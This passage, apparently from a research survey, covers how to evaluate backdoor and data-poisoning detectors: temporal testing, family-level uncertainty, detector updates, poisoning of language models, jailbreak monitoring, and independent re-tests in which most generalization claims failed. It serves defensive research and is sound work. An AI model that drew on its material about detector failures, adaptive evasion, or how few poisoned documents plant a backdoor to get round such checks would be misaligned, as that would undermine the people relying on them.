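AUT doesn't show whether a detector is getting better or worse. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) adds the Theil–Sen slope to measure this. It is the median of the slopes between all pairs of periods, so one unusual period has little influence. In the invented example, the six pairs have slopes of −12, −10.5, −9, −9, −7.5 and −6 percentage points per half-year, so the Theil–Sen slope is −9.

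A single starting date can also favour one detector. Chow and colleagues trained malware detectors on one year of data and tested them on the next, for four successive years. On one dataset, MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83, while Drebin had 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. Testing on only the last split would have put MalScan ahead of Drebin. The researchers recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, which were 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan and 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin.

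This is harder with backdoor detectors. A frozen detector has only one freeze date, so a strict test needs several detectors that the same team froze at different times. Retraining today's design on older attacks takes less work but gives only a held-out test.

### Why the family is the unit

Users want to know how a detector will handle attacks that don't exist yet, so the relevant sample size is the number of attack families. Suppose the testers decide in advance that a family counts as caught if the detector flags at least 80% of the models in that family. By this rule, the invented detector caught 8 of the 12 future families.

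A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of families, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 8/12 and n = 12, the interval runs from about 39% to 86%, so the test can't distinguish a detector that catches most future families from one that misses most of them. If the testers' rule had required 90% instead of 80%, only four families would have counted as caught, so they have to set the rule before seeing any results.

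Even a perfect record is weak evidence if it covers few families. If a detector misses 10% of families, the chance that it catches n in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29 (4.7%). A detector must therefore catch 29 families without a miss to support a family miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence. Catching all 12 would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. At six new families a year, as in the example, collecting 29 would take almost five years, so few detectors will be able to support such a claim soon.

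Testing thousands of models can still leave a detection rate uncertain if the models come from only a few families. Suppose a detector flags 804 of 1,200 backdoored models, or 67%, and the models come from 12 families. If each model were independent evidence, the 95% interval would be about 64% to 70%. But a detector that misses one model from a family will often miss the others. Calculating the interval from the spread between the 12 family averages widens it to about 45% to 89%, roughly what 23 independent models would give.

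Training 10,000 models per family instead of 100 would move each end of that interval by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra models would give a more precise detection rate for each of the 12 families, but no information about how well the detector would do on a thirteenth.

The apparent decline is also uncertain. Detection fell by 27 points between the first and last periods, but with three families in each, the standard error of that difference is about 29 points. The detector may work less well on newer attacks, or the last period may have included an unusually difficult family by chance. All these intervals assume that the tested families are a random sample of the attacks a user will face. Published attacks may not be representative, because researchers and criminals have different aims.

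### Retraining, active learning and rejection

In practice, designers keep updating a detector as new attacks appear, so testers are scoring the detector together with its rule for updating. In each period, they should run the current version on the new attacks before letting the designers update it, so that the detector isn't tested on attacks it has already trained on.

Kan and colleagues compared several update rules for Drebin and DeepDrebin on their 48 months of test apps. Full retraining adds every app, correctly labeled, to the training set each month. Active learning adds only the apps the detector is least certain about, so people have fewer to label. Rejection leaves the detector unchanged but quarantines uncertain apps, which someone then has to check.

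| Method | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | AUT of F1, Drebin | AUT of F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full retraining | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
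| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half the improvement that labelling all of them did. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that pace, labelling 1% would take 25 days of work over the four years, while labelling all of them would take almost seven years.

Rejection needs no labels for training, but it quarantined about 15% of the apps for Drebin and 17% for DeepDrebin. That is many times more apps than people had to label for the 1% version of active learning, and rejection also had a lower AUT. However, rejection stops a doubtful app before it does harm, whereas active learning helps only with later apps. Raising the share of malware in the training data from about 10% to 55% shrank Drebin's quarantine to 10,891 apps and raised its AUT slightly, to 0.56.

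Active learning and rejection both depend on the detector being uncertain when it is wrong. Herzog and colleagues tested this with ten Android malware classifiers, which they trained on 2021 data, updated monthly with 50 to 400 new labels, and scored from July 2022 to December 2024. F1 declined for every classifier, whatever the number of new labels. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence scores, and for most classifiers, rejecting uncertain apps lowered F1 on the apps that remained. The exceptions included all the versions that used Transcendent, the rejection method in Kan and colleagues' comparison, so the two studies are compatible.

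The steady decline did not appear on every dataset. A smaller selection of classifiers, tested on three older or differently collected datasets, declined mildly on one and not at all on the other two. Updating may therefore be enough in some settings, but testers shouldn't assume that it is.

Labels are probably harder to get for backdoors than for malware. An analyst can run a suspicious app and watch what it does, but a backdoored model behaves normally until someone finds the trigger. A tester already knows which models are poisoned, so a test of active learning can easily understate how hard labelling would be for a defender. The report should state how many labels each update used and how a defender could get them.

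### The delay before an update works

Designers often report how well an updated detector catches a new attack, but users also face the attack before the update. Suppose a detector catches 10% of the backdoors from a new family at first, and an update four months later raises this to 90%. If attackers use the family at a constant rate, the detector catches about 63% of its backdoors over the first year. A report should give the time from an attack's publication to the first version that catches it, and the detection rate during that delay.

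Automatic updates can shorten the delay when attacks change gradually. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a version that received correct labels every week. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, but the detector still missed most attacks of two entirely new kinds. A poisoning detector that learned from its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes, because it would train on any poison it missed as if it were clean.

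Their second method, active monitoring, runs when a model gives a harmful answer. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and checks whether the model answers those too, so it doesn't need to recognize the jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks that the retrained detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. A backdoor detector could likewise use a slower check of suspicious behaviour to find new attacks sooner, though the jailbreak results don't show that this would work.

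Attackers can also target the update process. However, Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks which fool a malware classifier can work less well on the drift detector that selects unusual samples for human review.

### Forgetting old attacks

A detector trained mainly on new attacks can lose its ability to recognize old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022), an early study of the problem in malware, compares methods for reducing forgetting with two baselines, one that takes no precautions and one that retrains on all available data every time. *MADAR* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that existing methods fell short on malware, although replay, which mixes old samples into the new training data, did better than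 the others.

Forgetting can make an update harmful overall. The invented detector flagged an average of about 26% of models from the four families it missed. Suppose an update raises this to 85% but lowers detection of known attacks from 97% to 88%. If every attack is either a known one or from those four families, the update raises overall detection only when the four families make up more than about 13% of attacks. Testers should rerun all earlier tests after each update and report any losses.

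### Poison already in the model

Antivirus software can delete an old malicious file once it can recognize the file. But if a detector recognizes poisoned data only after a model has trained on it, the model may already have the backdoor. The owner then has to retrain or repair the model, and the repair may fail.

Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even complete retraining fails if the owner has found only part of the poison, because the rest restores the backdoor. For example, if a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned documents and an updated detector finds 70% of them, 300 remain. That is more than the 250 that were enough to backdoor language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

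Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular samples without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image models, on the favourable assumption that the owner had already identified the poison. Their effectiveness varied considerably with the type and settings of the attack. A test of detector updates should therefore include models trained before the update, and measure the attack success rate after the owner has cleaned the data and retrained or repaired those models.

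### Limiting the damage by date

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a defence that can give a detector more time. The defence uses the date on which each training sample became available, without identifying which samples are poisoned. It assumes that attackers can't backdate samples to before the attack began.

They describe an attack by its earliness and its duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. Both counts include the first and last periods. If data collection ends in December and an attacker adds poison from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three.

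The defence, called temporal aggregation, works as follows:

1. Each month, train a new classifier on the data from the last n months only.
2. Keep the latest k classifiers.
3. For each input, let these classifiers vote and return the most common answer.

Suppose n is 1, k is 24, and an attack began eight months before data collection ended. The attack can affect at most the eight newest classifiers. If 13 of the 16 older ones vote for "politics" and three for "travel", the attacker can bring "travel" to at most 11 votes, so "politics" wins no matter how many poisoned samples the attacker added in those eight months. In general, the number of classifiers an attack can affect is at most its duration in months plus n − 1. A larger n gives each classifier more data but lets a short attack influence more votes.

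Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 news headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, which classifiers had to sort into 41 categories. For each of the last 35 months, the classifiers used only headlines from earlier months. With n = 1 and k = 24, the guarantee covered what they call a "sizable share" of the test headlines for attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

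"Sizable" is relative to a low baseline, since a single classifier trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time. The guarantee also fails if the dates are wrong. For instance, if an attacker edits an old web page and the collector trusts the page's original date, the new poison will be assigned to an old period. The method would be hard to use for large language models because each classifier sees only a small part of the data.

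Still, the result suggests scoring updates by comparing how long they take with how long the model can withstand an attack. If designers usually need four months to update a detector, and the model can withstand attacks that began up to eight months ago, they have time to remove the poison before it can change the protected predictions. Test reports should therefore state when each simulated attack began, how long it lasted, and how many samples it poisoned.

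### Reporting checklist

1. State what the detector judges, what access it needs, and which property of an attack it relies on.
2. Give the freeze date, the hash of the files, and the training cutoff of any language model inside the detector.
3. Say who chose the test attacks, who ran the test, and how many scored runs they allowed.
4. List every attack with its first public date and family, including the attacks you excluded and why.
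5. State the false positive rate you chose before the test, how you set the threshold, and the rate you measured in each period and on each source of clean items.
6. Report detection separately for new samples of known attacks, held-out families, later variants, future families and adaptive attacks.
7. Give the result for each family and name the worst family whose attack works.
8. Give the result for each period next to the AUT, and the direction of change.
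9. Report uncertainty with the attack family as the unit, and state the rule for counting a family as caught.
10. Give the poison rate, number of poisoned samples and attack success rate for each attack, with weak and strong versions separately.
11. Give precision at several values of prevalence.
12. For adaptive attacks, state what the attackers knew, their budget, and how well the attack worked without the detector.
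13. For each update, give the delay, the labels and quarantined items it required, and the results on all earlier attacks.
14. For data poisoning, give the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, including for models that trained before the update.

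## How often reported generalization has held up

None of the surveys and re-tests below follows a defined set of detectors to see what share of their generalization claims held up, and it is unclear whether any study has. Any answer has to combine what the designers originally tested with the results other people got when they re-ran the detectors.

### What designers test

The survey by Abad and colleagues covers 181 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular defences published elsewhere. It includes methods that repair models as well as detectors, so its percentages don't describe detectors alone.

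About 58% of the papers in the survey consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures contradict the claim in the survey's introduction that such tests almost never happen, but they don't measure how hard the attackers tried.

Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the survey's conclusion, the 73% figure is for those that used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is less plausible because most papers in the survey used three datasets.

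The attacks are also old. SIG, the newest of the five most common, dates from February 2019, so a defence published in 2025 and tested only on those five has been tested on attacks that are all at least about six years old. Most claims of generalization therefore started out with little evidence behind them, though they may still be true.

### Sixteen defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran a sample of the defences themselves. They put the number at 15 in some places and 16 in others, probably because their list has 16 names in 15 rows. Eight of the 16 are detectors:

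- Spectral Signatures, Incompatibility Clustering and Metasift examine training samples.
- Scale-Up and BadExpert examine inputs at run time.
- Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN examine finished models.

The other eight mainly change the training process or repair the model. The tests used five attacks, four network architectures, three datasets and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The 2,798 runs that finished, not counting Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, took more than 170 days of computing time.

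The first thing to check is whether the attacks worked without any defence. The table gives their average success rates over the four architectures.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| Blended | 100% | 59% | 88% |
| WaNet | 78% | 43% | 54% |
| AdvDoor | 4% | 99% | Below 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 69% | 0.9% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so a low success rate on those datasets is not evidence that a defence works. Narcissus is the only clean-label attack of the five attacks, so only the CIFAR-100 results show how well defences handle clean-label poisoning.

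The next table shows how well the attacks still worked after defense at a poison rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and architectures. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the model's accuracy on clean images. Models trained with neither poison nor a defense averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Detector (samples) | 80% / 55% | 98% / 16% |
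| Incompatibility Clustering | Detector (samples) | 80% / 67% | Did not finish |
| Metasift | Detector (samples) | 48% / 12% | 0.5% / 71% |
| Scale-Up | Detector (inputs) | 78% / 61% | 87% / 19% |
| BadExpert | Detector (inputs) | 88% / 82% | 69% / 77% |
| NAD | Training or repair | 21% / 62% | 50% / 0.1% |
| PDB | Training or repair | 22% / 62% | Did not finish |
| I-BAU | Training or repair | 26% / 39% | 4% / 2% |

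On CIFAR-100, the detectors did worse than the repair methods. Four of the five detectors left most of the backdoors working, and the fifth, Metasift, ruined the model. Among the repair methods, NAD and PDB cut the success rate of attacks with simple triggers to 1% or less. The results reversed on ImageNet-1K, where NAD left the model with 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, while Metasift stopped all three working attacks with no visible harm to the model.

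Defences could fail even against an easy attack. With Incompatibility Clustering in place, BadNets still had a 94% success rate on CIFAR-100. Results also depended on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

To test the three model detectors, the researchers poisoned ten models per setting and counted how many each detector identified. The detectors usually caught BadNets and AdvDoor where those attacks worked, but usually missed Narcissus. Neural Cleanse predates AdvDoor by about two years, so catching AdvDoor is a modest success against a future attack. The experiment as described used only poisoned models, so it gives no false positive rate.

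All of these results use the default settings in each defence's official code. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are, and Metasift's swing between datasets suggests that they are right. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to about 13% even without any poison, which someone tuning it for that dataset would surely have noticed. Still, most users will start with the defaults, and users can't tune a detector against an attack they don't know. The re-test is good evidence about the defences as released, but weaker evidence about the ideas behind them.

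Abad and colleagues used five published attacks and don't describe adapting any of them to the defences, although the introduction also describes the re-test as using adaptive attacks. The experiments therefore show how well the defences work on other datasets and against public attacks, but not against an attacker who tailors an attack to each defence.

For text data, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters which caught every sample of an older poison caught less than 6% of the samples of a new one. They flagged about the same share of clean data.

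### Detectors in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants (clients) train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some clients can send updates that plant a backdoor, so detectors on the server check updates instead of samples or models.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared six such detectors under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients but didn't know which defence the server used. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for three attacks. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates caught, then the attack success rate near the end of the attack.

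| Detector | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 58% | – / 97% | – / 100% |
| FLAME | 12% / 84% | 10% / 100% | 11% / 100% |
| DeepSight | 10% / 68% | 3% / 97% | 1% / 100% |
| RFLBAT | 36% / 39% | 36% / 94% | 35% / 100% |
| MKrum | 83% / 12% | 85% / 61% | 82% / 100% |
| Indicator | 67% / 82% | 94% / 17% | 99% / 100% |
| FLDetector | 20% / 52% | 20% / 94% | 20% / 100% |

MKrum looks best, but the researchers gave it the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. Indicator caught nearly all the malicious updates in two of the three columns, with a precision of only about 13%. Flagging every update would give a precision of about 15% in this set-up, so Indicator hardly distinguished malicious updates from benign ones.

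Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL and IBA defeat all six detectors, and that precision and recall drop to nearly random levels. Their figures support the claim about IBA's success rate but not the other claims. MKrum's precision and recall stayed above 80%, and Indicator cut A3FL's success rate from 97% to 17%. IBA is also a special case because its triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has. They worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, and removing malicious updates can't fix those weaknesses.

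The benchmark also covers aggregation rules, which limit the influence of unusual updates without flagging them. Their effectiveness depended on the attackers' timing. With the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate under trimmed mean was 0.8% when all the attackers struck in a single round and 83% when they took part repeatedly. Under Krum, it was 76% in a single round and 5% with repeated participation. Testing either rule under only one condition could therefore have made it look excellent or terrible.

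### A count of claims and later tests

The count includes a detector of backdoored models if it meets two conditions. First, its own paper, or a later paper that tests it, must present it as working on a broad range of attacks without the attack type being specified in advance. Second, it must have been re-tested, either in an adaptive test or on an attack whose designers call it new, with results for both backdoored and clean models.

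A claim holds up if the detector catches at least 80% of the backdoored models, averaged over attacks, and flags at most 15% of the clean ones. If only AUC is available, it must average at least 0.9. These limits are arbitrary, and 15% is lenient for anyone who expects backdoors to be rare.

Most of the re-tests come from two papers. Yang and colleagues used the lowest poison rates that still gave effective attacks. The table shows averages over their eight standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran seven existing detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, mostly at a 10% poison rate. They adjusted each detector's threshold for every combination of dataset and architecture.

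FeatureRE searches for triggers in a network's internal features instead of its input. FreeEagle and BARBIE analyse the later layers of a network and need no data. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe FreeEagle as "effective against various complex backdoor attacks".

| Detector | Claim | Later test | Type | Result | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | No assumption about the attack strategy | Latent attack | New according to its designers, held-out by public dates | AUC 0.93–0.99 | Yes |
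| MNTD, plain | Same | Attacker with full knowledge | Adaptive, by its designers | Always evaded | No |
| MNTD, robust | Same | Attacker with full knowledge | Adaptive, by its designers | Average AUC about 0.89 | Narrowly no |
| FeatureRE | No knowledge of how the trigger is added | Yu and colleagues | Independent re-test | 44% caught, 12% false positives | No |
| UNICORN | Same | Yang and colleagues | Independent re-test | 53% caught, 48% false positives | No |
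| BTI-DBF | Same | Yang and colleagues | Independent re-test | 56% caught, 100% false positives | No |
| MMBD | Any type of trigger | Yang and colleagues | Re-test, partly by its designers | 72% caught, 14% false positives | Only for five of eight attacks |
| MMBD | Same | Yu and colleagues | Independent re-test | 35% caught, 19% false positives | No |
| FreeEagle | Various complex attacks | Yu and colleagues | Independent re-test | 35% caught, 12.5% false positives | No |
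| BARBIE | No knowledge of the attack | Yu and colleagues | Independent re-test | 88% caught, 59% false positives | No |
| MMBD-CSO | Any type of trigger, including weak ones | Attack on its main assumption | Adaptive, by its designers | 90–100% caught, 4% false positives | Yes |

Claims of generalization held up in two of the eleven tests, both run by the detector's own designers. None held up in the six independent re-tests, each of a different detector. Those six aren't a random sample of all such detectors, but even if they were, the true share of claims that hold up could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

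The verdicts don't depend much on the exact limits. Lowering the required detection rate to 70% would change only MMBD's result in the test by Yang and colleagues. BARBIE would have passed on its detection rate alone, which is why the false positive rate belongs in the table.

The two re-tests of MMBD gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger, it caught 82% of the models that Yang and colleagues built. In one of the experiments by Yu and colleagues, it caught only 10 of 48 ResNet-18 models on the same dataset, also with patch triggers and with a similar false positive rate. Poison rates can't explain the gap, because Yang and colleagues used lower rates, which usually make backdoors harder to detect. Differences in training may be the reason, since Yan and colleagues showed that training intensity can determine whether a detector works. Another possible reason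 is that Yang's co-authors, Miller and Kesidis, know how to run MMBD well because they helped to design it.

None of the eleven is a strict test on future attacks. A test of Neural Cleanse by Yang and colleagues comes closer, though the table omits this detector because it was built for small triggers. They ran the 2019 detector, staying close to the original code, on attacks from 2021 and 2022. On CIFAR-10 it caught 26% of the WaNet models and none of the BppAttack models, with 28% false positives. On traffic signs it caught 72% of the WaNet models and all of the BppAttack models, with 38% false positives. An old detector can catch an attack its designers had never heard of, but here its success depended on the dataset, and its false positive rate was too high for most uses.

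A larger study had similar results. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested detectors that need no data, a group that includes MMBD, FreeEagle and BARBIE, on more than 30,000 models. The detectors failed on most pre-trained models, which their designers had rarely included in their own tests.

### Which way the record is biased

The people who publish these results usually have an interest in them, and so the count can't be read as a survival rate.

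Researchers who publish attacks pick defences that they can beat, and they have little reason to run those defences well. This makes detectors look worse than they are. For example, Dao and colleagues found that the published code for 3DFed, a federated-learning attack, contained a faulty version of DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates than the real one. Claims about attacks can fail too. A3FL became much less effective when Dao and colleagues corrected an error in its code. The table contains no results from attack papers, but many of the best-known defeats of detectors come from them.

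Designers of rival detectors have a similar incentive, and all six independent re-tests in the table come from papers that introduce a competing detector. The figures from Yu and colleagues also show signs of haste. The paper reports that Neural Cleanse caught 47% of all backdoored models, but its results for the four datasets imply 56%. A companion paper, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, gives exactly the same rates for BARBIE on a test set of a different size. The two benchmarks overlap, so counting the companion paper as a second re-test would only repeat the first.

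Tests that designers run on their own detectors bias the answer the other way, toward success. The designers choose the attacks and decide how much effort to put into adaptive ones, and a detector that fails may never be published. Both successes in the table come from this kind of test. For MMBD-CSO, the adaptive attack used a single target class.

Default settings from another dataset make a detector look worse than it is, as they probably did for Metasift. Tuning thresholds on labelled backdoored models overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because a real user has no such models from a future attack. Yu and colleagues tuned the older detectors this way, so badly chosen thresholds probably don't explain those detectors' poor results. Counting an attack that never worked as a success for the defence also inflates the score.

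Some claims never get a second test. About 20% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed don't provide code, and researchers have had little time to re-test claims from 2025 and 2026. It is hard to tell whether the missing re-tests make generalization look better or worse than it is. Researchers may prefer to test detectors with a strong reputation, which would leave out weaker ones, but a re-test that confirms a detector's claims is also harder to publish than one that refutes them.

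The TrojAI programme avoided several of these problems because its testers weren't promoting their own detector and ran the teams' own software. Its detectors still did poorly on later rounds, so careless re-tests by rivals are unlikely to explain all the failures in the table.
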